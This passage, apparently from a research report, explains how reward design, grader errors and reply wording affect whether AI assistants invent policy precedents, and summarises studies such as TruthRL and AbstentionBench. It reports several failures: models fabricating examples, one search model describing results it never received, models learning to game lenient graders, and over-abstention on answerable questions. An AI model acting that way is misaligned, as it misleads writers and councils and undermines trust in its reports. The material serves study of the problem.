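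Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for tests. They want each question to state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it. Developers can also use the rule as a training reward.

### Scoring a list of three cities

The rule covers single answers, but it extends naturally to lists if the grader scores each city separately. With t at 0.75, possible replies to the three-city request would score as follows:

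| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| City A and two invented cities | 1 − 3 − 3 = −5 |
| Three invented cities | −3 − 3 − 3 = −9 |
| City A, and "I don't know of a second or third" | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |
| "I don't know of any" | 0 |

The penalty gives the model a reason to stop after City A.

A single score for the whole list would discourage good lists. If an assistant is 90% sure of each of three cities, and the chances are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. That is below the threshold, so the assistant would score better on average by withholding the list, even though each city is worth naming.

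The grader also needs rules for other replies. It should treat "No other city has a levy" as a claim rather than an abstention, and deduct 3 points if another city has one. For City B, it should deduct 3 points if the assistant calls the city's ban a levy, and nothing if the assistant correctly calls it a ban. These list rules are a proposal, and nobody has tested them on policy requests.

### Three-way rewards

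*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of the penalty that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

The training method compares attempts at the same question. Suppose one attempt abstains and another invents an answer. A right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0 and the invented answer −1, which makes abstaining more likely. On a question where the other attempt is right, the same reward makes abstaining less likely, because the abstention scores below average.

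Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
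| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-way reward cut errors by more than half. The share of right answers was only about one point lower than the original model's, but almost six points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. When the model had documents to read, errors fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. The benefit was smaller for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, whose errors fell from 28.6% to 21.0%.

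Results on school mathematics problems suggest that the model trained with the three-way reward had learned more than a habit of declining. It abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. The model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" abstained on 91.3%, although the original model could solve most of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, answering pays when p is above (1 + a)/2, which gives the thresholds in this table. The results are for CRAG, with documents:

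| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They preferred the middle setting because they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones. If an invented example loses three times as many points as a real one earns, the last setting does better, averaging 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6 for the middle one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off. Moderate rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

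### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also give an answer together with a number saying how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded both parts:

score = r − (c − r)²

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. A right answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04.

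Suppose again that City C has a 20% chance of being right. The model's average score is 0.04 if it says 20% and −0.45 if it says 90%. In general, the model does best by stating the true chance p, which gives an average score of p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

Some measures of confidence lack this second property. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer given with an honest 20% confidence would average about −0.30, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would score 0. A model could then score higher by naming a clearly wrong city than by giving its best guess.

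Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions. Each question came with a set of paragraphs, and they sometimes removed the ones needed to answer it. Accuracy was 62.1%, about the same as with a right-or-wrong reward (63.0%). The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3. On six other question sets, it fell from 46 points to 21. Policy requests would also differ from the training questions, so the 21-point gap is probably the better guide to them.

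This method always produces an answer. Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model would give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge. The model would label City C "20%", and a hurried writer might drop the label. Software could hide every city below a chosen confidence, but the quality of the result would then depend on whether someone had set that cut-off.

Confidence and penalties are closely related. A stated confidence of 60% implies that the model would answer at any threshold below 0.6 and abstain at any above it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rescales the penalty rule so that an error loses at most 1 point, then averages it over all thresholds, which gives the same formula that Damani and colleagues used.

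Wu and colleagues also trained a model to give its confidence in separate parts of an answer, so that software could highlight the doubtful ones. In a list of cities, for example, the software could mark City C but not City A. They trained the model on mathematics and judged only the final result, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a list of unrelated precedents.

### Following a threshold in the request

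Ideally, one model would follow whatever threshold the writer chose. Wu and colleagues tried to train this directly by putting a random threshold in each prompt and applying the matching penalty for errors. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even when errors carried no penalty.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced this failure partly to a step in the training method. After subtracting the average score of a group of attempts, the method divides by how widely the scores vary. For example, two abstentions and two wrong answers score 0, 0, −1 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 0, 0, −9 and −9 at 0.9. After both steps, each set becomes 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the harsher penalty has no extra effect on training. Most groups contained only one or two different scores, so the size of the penalty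 was lost in them.

He and colleagues removed the division. This led to very large penalties at high thresholds, which could outweigh everything else, so they gradually shrank the scores at those thresholds during training. Shrinking all three scores by the same factor doesn't change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Qwen3-4B was trained on 30,000 mathematics and encyclopedia questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A rough estimate from these averages is that wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers from 55% to 41%.

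This is the most useful of the 2026 methods for a briefing writer, who could set the threshold at 0.5 for leads and 0.9 for publishable examples. But the model still fell short of the threshold set in the prompt, with about one answer in five wrong at 0.9.

### How ordinary reinforcement learning reduces abstention

Reinforcement learning can also make the problem worse. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

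The 24% figure comes from two 2025 models and concerns reasoning training in general. Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, provides more direct evidence on reinforcement learning. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers then reduced it. A language model judged the abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

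Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar loss. They trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. This lowered refusal rates on unanswerable questions, in some cases by 80% or more. To counter this, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, made by removing a necessary fact or making it vague, and gave a point on these only for "I don't know".

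| Model | Refused unanswerable factual questions, ordinary training | With the remedy | School mathematics right, ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

The remedy worked well for the three larger models, though their scores fell by 2 to 5 points on school mathematics and by 3 to 10 points on one set of competition problems. However, the answerable sets were all mathematics. The factual set contained only questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that said "I don't know" to every one would have scored 100%.

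When a question has an answer, the reward also gives the same score, 0, to a wrong reply and an unnecessary "I don't know". This matters for precedents because if some small town does have a night levy and the model can't name it, a guess scores no worse than abstaining. The remedy trains a model to recognise requests that nobody could meet, but not to abstain when an example exists that it can't supply. A penalty for wrong answers covers both cases.

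These findings are evidence against one kind of reward, not against reinforcement learning in general. Using the same model and data, Wei and colleagues found that abstention disappeared under their right-or-wrong reward but survived under their three-way reward. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but fail to say so, which suggests they still have an ability that training could reward.

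### Errors by the grader

All of these rewards depend on knowing which answers are right. Without an answer key for night levies, the grader has to check whether each one exists, and its mistakes lead to wrong rewards in training.

Let q again be the chance that the grader accepts an invented example. With a penalty of 3, an invented city scores q − 3 × (1 − q) on average, which is above zero only if q is more than 0.75. Under right-or-wrong grading, inventing beats abstaining whenever q is above zero, so the penalty gives some protection against a grader that accepts inventions. But q is an average, and training will favour the kinds of invention that are accepted more often. If the grader nearly always accepts claims about famous cities, the model can learn to attach its inventions to those. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, warns that language models acting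 as judges favour longer answers and often pass fluent falsehoods as correct.

A grader can also reject a real example, with probability s. A model that is certain of a real town then scores (1 − s) − 3s on average, which is above zero only if s is below 0.25. A grader that searches the web and fails to find a third of small councils' real schemes would therefore teach the model to withhold such schemes. A higher penalty makes training more sensitive to this error, though less sensitive to graders accepting invented examples.

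When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, so abstaining earned more reward than answering.

The questions can be faulty too. Shi and colleagues reviewed a sample of their unanswerable problems and judged about 13% of the sample unsuitable, some because they still had an answer. In policy writing, researchers might label a request as having no real example because they missed a town that fits. Training would then reward "I don't know" and penalise the model for naming that town.

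People could grade more reliably, but reinforcement learning needs many grades. With 1,000 requests and eight attempts at each, one pass through the data produces 8,000 answers. Grading them would take about 670 hours at five minutes per answer, the rate of the human checkers in HalluHard. It would be more practical for researchers to list the correct answers to each request in advance, using registers and council records, and have a language model compare each reply with the list. Replies that name a town not on the list could go to a person or be left out of the grading.

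### Abstaining too often and naming only famous cities

Under the penalty rule, a model that always abstains scores 0, which beats frequent guessing. If right answers are rare, training can settle on always abstaining. The three-way reward protects against this mainly by comparing attempts at the same question, since an abstention loses to any right answer.

Other methods strengthen this protection:

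- *REIN* (2026) explicitly penalises an abstention if another attempt at the same question was right.
- *KARL* (2026) uses the model's attempts to keep estimating what it knows as training proceeds. It separates learning to answer from learning to abstain, so that the model doesn't settle on abstention too early.
- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) deals with assistants that search, for which refusing is easier than a long search. It lowers the reward for refusing when the model refuses too often, and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.
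- *Abstain-R1* also rewards the model for correctly saying what is missing from an unanswerable question, which a stock refusal doesn't do.

Shi and colleagues discourage needless abstention through their mix of questions, 90% of which reward only a right answer. In a tenth of their training examples, He and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so abstaining never scores higher than answering. The confidence reward doesn't need a safeguard like these because the model always answers, but a strict cut-off applied afterwards can still hide real examples.

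One weakness of comparing attempts is that the model can learn to abstain on facts it partly knows. If it can name a real town in one attempt out of 50, a group of eight attempts will usually contain no right answer. Learning to abstain may be acceptable for a briefing, since an assistant that is right so rarely should abstain, but training may erase the obscure precedents that writers most need help with.

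It is harder to stop a model from naming only famous cities. The three-way reward gives the same point for London as for a market town, and London is the safer choice whenever both fit the request. The benchmarks don't reveal this behaviour because their questions generally have one right answer, while a request for a city that charges cars has many.

One remedy is to give more points for a rare example, but this also changes the threshold for answering. If a right answer earns w points and a wrong one loses L, answering raises the expected score when the probability p of being right is above L/(w + L). Doubling the reward for a small town from 1 to 2 while leaving the penalty at 3 lowers the threshold from 75% to 60%, which encourages guesses about small towns. To keep the threshold at 75%, the penalty has to double too, to 6. A simpler remedy is to write requests that famous cities can't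 satisfy, such as one for a town with fewer than 50,000 people.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has said it prefers a correct answer to no answer, and no answer to a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it has no numbers. Penalties of 0.1 and 9 for a wrong answer both fit the ranking. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, the first penalty makes answering worthwhile at about a 9% chance of being right, and the second only at 90%. Readers also can't tell from the ranking what reward, if any, OpenAI uses to train models to follow it.

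Researchers at Meta helped develop TruthRL, and researchers at ByteDance worked on the method that follows a threshold in the prompt. Both groups published results for open models such as Llama and Qwen. The papers show that the companies' researchers have studied such rewards, but not that the companies use them to train their own assistants.

Writers can still test an assistant by giving it the same 100 policy requests twice, once with a stated threshold of 0.5 and once with 0.9, and checking the named examples. If it abstains equally often both times, it isn't following the threshold. If it abstains more at 0.9 but the remaining examples are no more accurate, it is more cautious but no better at choosing which examples to withhold.

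## How an assistant should say that it has no example

A good reply to the request for three cities with a night delivery levy could read:

> I know of one city with a night delivery levy, not three. City A charges lorries that unload in its centre between midnight and five in the morning. City B has a similar policy, but it bans night deliveries instead of charging for them. I answered from memory and haven't searched the web. You could look for others by searching for "night unloading charge" in the local language, or by asking the transport departments of cities that restrict lorries at night.

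The first sentence states the gap, so a writer who reads no further still knows that the list is short. It also gives a number, because "I could only find limited examples" would leave the writer guessing whether there was one city or none.

The assistant mentions City B's ban in the same sentence as the city's name, so anyone who copies the sentence also copies the difference. In the last two sentences, the assistant tells the writer how far it looked and where to look next. Nobody seems to have tested such a reply on people who write policy briefs, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on studies of other subjects.

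A small phrase can contradict an assistant's admission that it lacks examples. "Cities such as City A have introduced a levy" is wrong if City A is the only one the assistant knows of, because "such as" implies that there are others.

### Wording for each state of knowledge

The reply should claim no more than the assistant can establish. These samples cover the states of knowledge described at the start, along with the case where the writer has already named a city:

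| What the assistant can establish | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| It knows a real example | City A has a night delivery levy. |
| It recalls none and has not searched | I don't know of a city with a night delivery levy. I haven't searched, and there may be small schemes I never learned about. |
| It has searched and found none | I found no city with a night delivery levy. I searched the web in English and German for "night delivery levy" and "night unloading charge". I didn't check council minutes. |
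| It has proof that none exists | No city in this country has a night delivery levy, because national law forbids councils to charge for deliveries. I haven't checked other countries. |
| It can't confirm a city that the writer named | I can't confirm that City C has a night delivery levy. Where did you read about it? |

If the assistant says how it searched, a colleague can see what is still unchecked. The language of the search matters too. Jung and Gonen expect web search to be less useful outside English, where it may find too few matches for things that do exist. If an assistant searches in English and finds no example from a Portuguese town, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

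The assistant's account of its search also has to be true. Search-R1, the small search model mentioned earlier, described results it had never received, so it would be safer for the software to add the list of searches than for the model to write it from memory.

An assistant may vaguely associate City C with lorry charges and think there is a 20% chance that the city has such a levy. If the writer asked for leads to check, it can reply, "City C may have one, but I'm not confident. I'd check with the council before using it." If the writer asked for text to publish, the assistant should leave the city out, because the warning could easily be lost in editing.

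An assistant needs slightly different wording when a request is about a named body. Two of PhantomBench's five kinds of abstention would be risky in a briefing. In one, the assistant guesses what the body is from the parts of its name, as in "The Quiet Kerb Partnership is probably a group of councils working on noise." In the other, it withholds a detail but treats the body as real, as in "The partnership has not published its budget."

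In a third kind of response, the assistant suggests a similar name in case the user mistyped. This can help if the assistant makes clear that it is describing a different body. In the remaining two kinds, the assistant expresses uncertainty or asks for context, and these work well together: "I don't know of a body with that name. Do you have a link or a document that mentions it?"

### Inventions inside an admission

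An assistant can correctly say that it has no example and then invent something in the next sentence. This happened in 11 (17.2%) of the 64 abstaining replies that Jung and Gonen read. All 11 were among the 23 replies that made specific claims about something related.

They give two examples of replies to a question about where the made-up "Delta Air train crash" took place. Mistral 7B called it "not a widely known aviation incident", then described a shuttle train collision at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B also wrote that the event did not seem to be well documented, but added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

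There were only 64 replies, so the 95% confidence interval for the share containing an error is wide, at about 10 to 28%. The sample also mixed several models and types of question. Of the 23 replies that included specific related facts, almost half contained an error. The other 41 included nothing specific enough to check.

In the levy reply, the assistant is most likely to invent something new in the near miss or in the advice on where to look. It should be as sure of City B's ban as it is of City A's levy, and leave City B out if it isn't. The advice is safest when it names a kind of source. "Ask the city's transport department" can hardly be false, but "contact the European Night Freight Network" could send the writer looking for another body that doesn't exist.

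### Labelled hypotheticals

A made-up illustration is legitimate when it explains how a policy would work or takes the reader through a calculation. It can't serve as evidence that the policy has worked anywhere. For the levy, an assistant could write:

> Imagine a port city where 300 lorries unload every night. If a levy moved a tenth of them to the daytime, residents would hear 30 fewer lorries a night.

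The wording itself marks the example as hypothetical. The first sentence has "Imagine" and the second has "if" and "would", so either sentence still reads as hypothetical when someone copies it alone. A heading such as "Hypothetical example" or a note at the end of the assistant's reply doesn't offer the same protection, because a colleague who pastes one sentence into a brief will leave the heading or note behind.

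Writers can test an illustration by pasting each sentence into an empty document and asking whether a stranger would take it for a report of something real. "Residents now hear 30 fewer lorries a night" fails this test because nothing in it shows that the residents are invented. In a longer illustration, a made-up name like "Exampleton" can mark each sentence it appears in as hypothetical. A chart needs the word "hypothetical" inside the image, since people often copy charts without their captions.

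The figures should look like assumptions too. Readers can easily recognise a tenth of 300 lorries as a round number chosen for the sum, whereas a fall of 28.7% looks like a measurement. Invented quotations are harder to label safely. Campaign leaflets often feature a named resident, and once a designer puts the words in large type beside a photograph, few readers will notice a small note that the resident is imaginary. It would be better to use a real quotation or leave a gap for one.

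### When to use a placeholder

Some sentences need a fact, and a hypothetical can't supply it. If the draft argues that other cities have already adopted the levy, the assistant can leave a visible gap:

> City A charges lorries that unload at night, and so does [REAL EXAMPLE NEEDED: second city that charges lorries for unloading at night].

The capitals and brackets make the gap easy to see and to search for before publication. The description repeats the feature the example must have, so a colleague is less likely to fill the gap with City B. The placeholder should not suggest a candidate, because one careless edit could turn "[City C?]" into a claim about City C. If everyone overlooks the placeholder, the published brief will look unfinished but won't mislead the council.

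A placeholder also fits into a template's text box, so the rest of the form stays usable. Some models in PhantomFill instead refused to complete the form at all. Software that publishes completed forms automatically should stop when it finds a placeholder.

A placeholder implies that somebody can fill it. If the assistant has proof that no second example exists, or the team has already looked hard and found none, it should rewrite the sentence to need only one example: "City A already charges lorries that unload at night, and we propose that our city do the same."

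### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. One of the five values it is organised around is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In the sample reply, the assistant covers all three by saying that it knows about City A's levy, has not searched, and can't tell whether other cities have one.

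Earlier versions give more detail. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed trying to avoid factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. In another version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, OpenAI told models not to lie "either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context". Under that rule, an assistant could neither invent City C's levy nor list City B without mentioning the ban.

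Some of these rules are easier to override than others. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override what OpenAI calls user-level principles, while guidelines are weak defaults that can be overridden even without an explicit instruction. In the February 2025 version, the rule against lying was a user-level principle and the advice to express uncertainty was a guideline. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

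If those two rules are still at the same levels, a house style that calls for confident prose might allow an assistant to leave out expressions of doubt, but only an explicit instruction from the user would allow it to make a false statement.

OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed rules on style and wants models to follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A writer could therefore set a standing preference, such as "If you have fewer real examples than I ask for, say how many you have in your first sentence."

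*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. Its section on honesty has no specific rule about invented examples, but several general rules apply to them. Claude should acknowledge when it lacks knowledge, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or misleading implications. If Claude knew of only one city, this would rule out "cities such as City A", which implies that it knows of others. Anthropic also objects to deliberately vague answers that placate people, and "Experience in other cities varies" would be one in the same situation.

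Anthropic wants Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, so if a user asks for several cities and Claude can name only one, it should explain why the list is short. But Anthropic also counts needless caveats and "wishy-washy" responses as faults. One sentence about the missing cities meets both demands, but a paragraph on how unreliable language models are in general would be a needless caveat.

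Anthropic also limits what operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can have it do. They may restrict its tasks or rename it, but may not have it provide false information that could deceive the user. A compulsory case study box therefore does not permit Claude to invent a case study.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules describe what the companies are aiming for, so they are poor evidence of how often either company's assistants say when they have no example. OpenAI admits that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes. The web page for Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* has a similar warning about Claude, and explains that some specialised models don't fully fit the document.

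### Whether an advocacy task loosens the duty

A campaigner who asks for a persuasive paragraph knows that it will be one-sided. Speechwriters and barristers routinely write one-sided texts, and nobody calls them liars for leaving the other side's case to its own advocates. An assistant that interrupted every paragraph with objections would do the job badly and treat the campaigner as naive.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. It distinguishes sincere assertions, which Claude puts forward as true, from performative ones, which both Claude and the user know do not directly express Claude's views. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is performative, so Claude is not lying if the essay departs from its considered views, though it might add a caveat.

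That defence depends on what the user knows. The campaigner knows that the paragraph argues for one side, but doesn't know that City C's levy is made up and will take the sentence about it as fact. A barrister may choose which witnesses to call but can't invent one. A request for persuasion is also hardly an explicit request for falsehoods under OpenAI's hierarchy.

What the campaigner would want after learning the facts also matters. The new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, tells models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. Most campaigners would surely want to know that an opponent could disprove their second precedent with one call to City C. The Australian academics had to apologise for their invented case studies.

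The case is harder if the campaigner knows there is no second city and asks the assistant to invent one and present it as real. The assistant then deceives nobody in the conversation, and Anthropic says its honesty principles cover only Claude's own assertions, so the request falls under its principles on avoiding harm instead. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive essays or help people produce them, and it asks Claude to weigh harms against benefits. An invented city would harm the council, which would be voting on false evidence, and the residents who live with the result. The campaigner can make the same case with City A or a labelled hypothetical, so the assistant should decline to present an invented city as real and offer one of those.

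An assistant therefore has more freedom in advocacy to choose which facts to include and emphasize, but its examples must still be real. If shopkeepers in City A complained about the levy, the assistant can leave that out of the paragraph. It should still mention the complaints to the campaigner outside the draft, since opponents will probably bring them up.

The draft also has to be true without that note, because the council will see only the draft. It could say, "City A already charges lorries that unload in its centre at night, and our city should do the same." The more stirring "Our residents deserve the same quiet nights" would mislead the council, because it implies that the levy reduced noise in City A, which nobody measured.

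### How readers respond to expressions of doubt

Researchers have tested how people react when an AI system sounds unsure, though not with policy briefs. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. They compared AI answers that expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") with answers that expressed it impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

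The first-person wording made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. The impersonal wording had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Further analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people relied less on the system's wrong answers, although they still relied on some of them.

This is a reason to prefer "I don't know of a second city" to the impersonal "It is unclear whether other cities have a levy", which can also sound like a claim about all cities. The experiment is weaker evidence about replies that give no answer at all, because each reply that expressed doubt still contained an answer that people could accept or reject.

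*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They overestimated accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

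The researchers then changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's confidence. This narrowed the gap between the two levels of confidence and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that sounds equally sure of City A and City C withholds information the writer could have used. The result on length also supports keeping admissions short, since three fluent paragraphs about a doubtful levy might make the writer trust the example more.

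One objection is that hedging makes an assistant less useful, which is true if it hedges on everything. A caveat is useful only if the assistant leaves it off the examples it has good reason to trust. Suppose an assistant supplies 100 examples, of which 20 are invented. If it attaches the same caveat to all 100, the writer can't tell which ones to check. If it attaches the caveat to only 25, and 15 of those are invented, then 60% of the marked examples are false, compared with about 7% of the rest.

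The second objection is that people ignore hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides some support. In its experiments, people relied heavily on models' answers both when the wording expressed certainty and when it was plain. It also found that the people who rate text for training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A developer that follows such ratings too closely could train its models to leave out the admissions that writers need.

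This objection is much stronger against a hedged name than against an abstention. A hurried writer can delete "possibly" from "possibly City C" and keep the city, but "I don't know of a second city" leaves no name to keep. The writer may still switch to an assistant that names three cities, so an honest assistant can lose users to a less honest one, at least until somebody checks the names.

The council will learn of anything the assistant admits only if the writer includes it in the brief. One sentence is enough, such as "City A is the only city we know of with a night delivery levy", which remains true if a second city turns up later.
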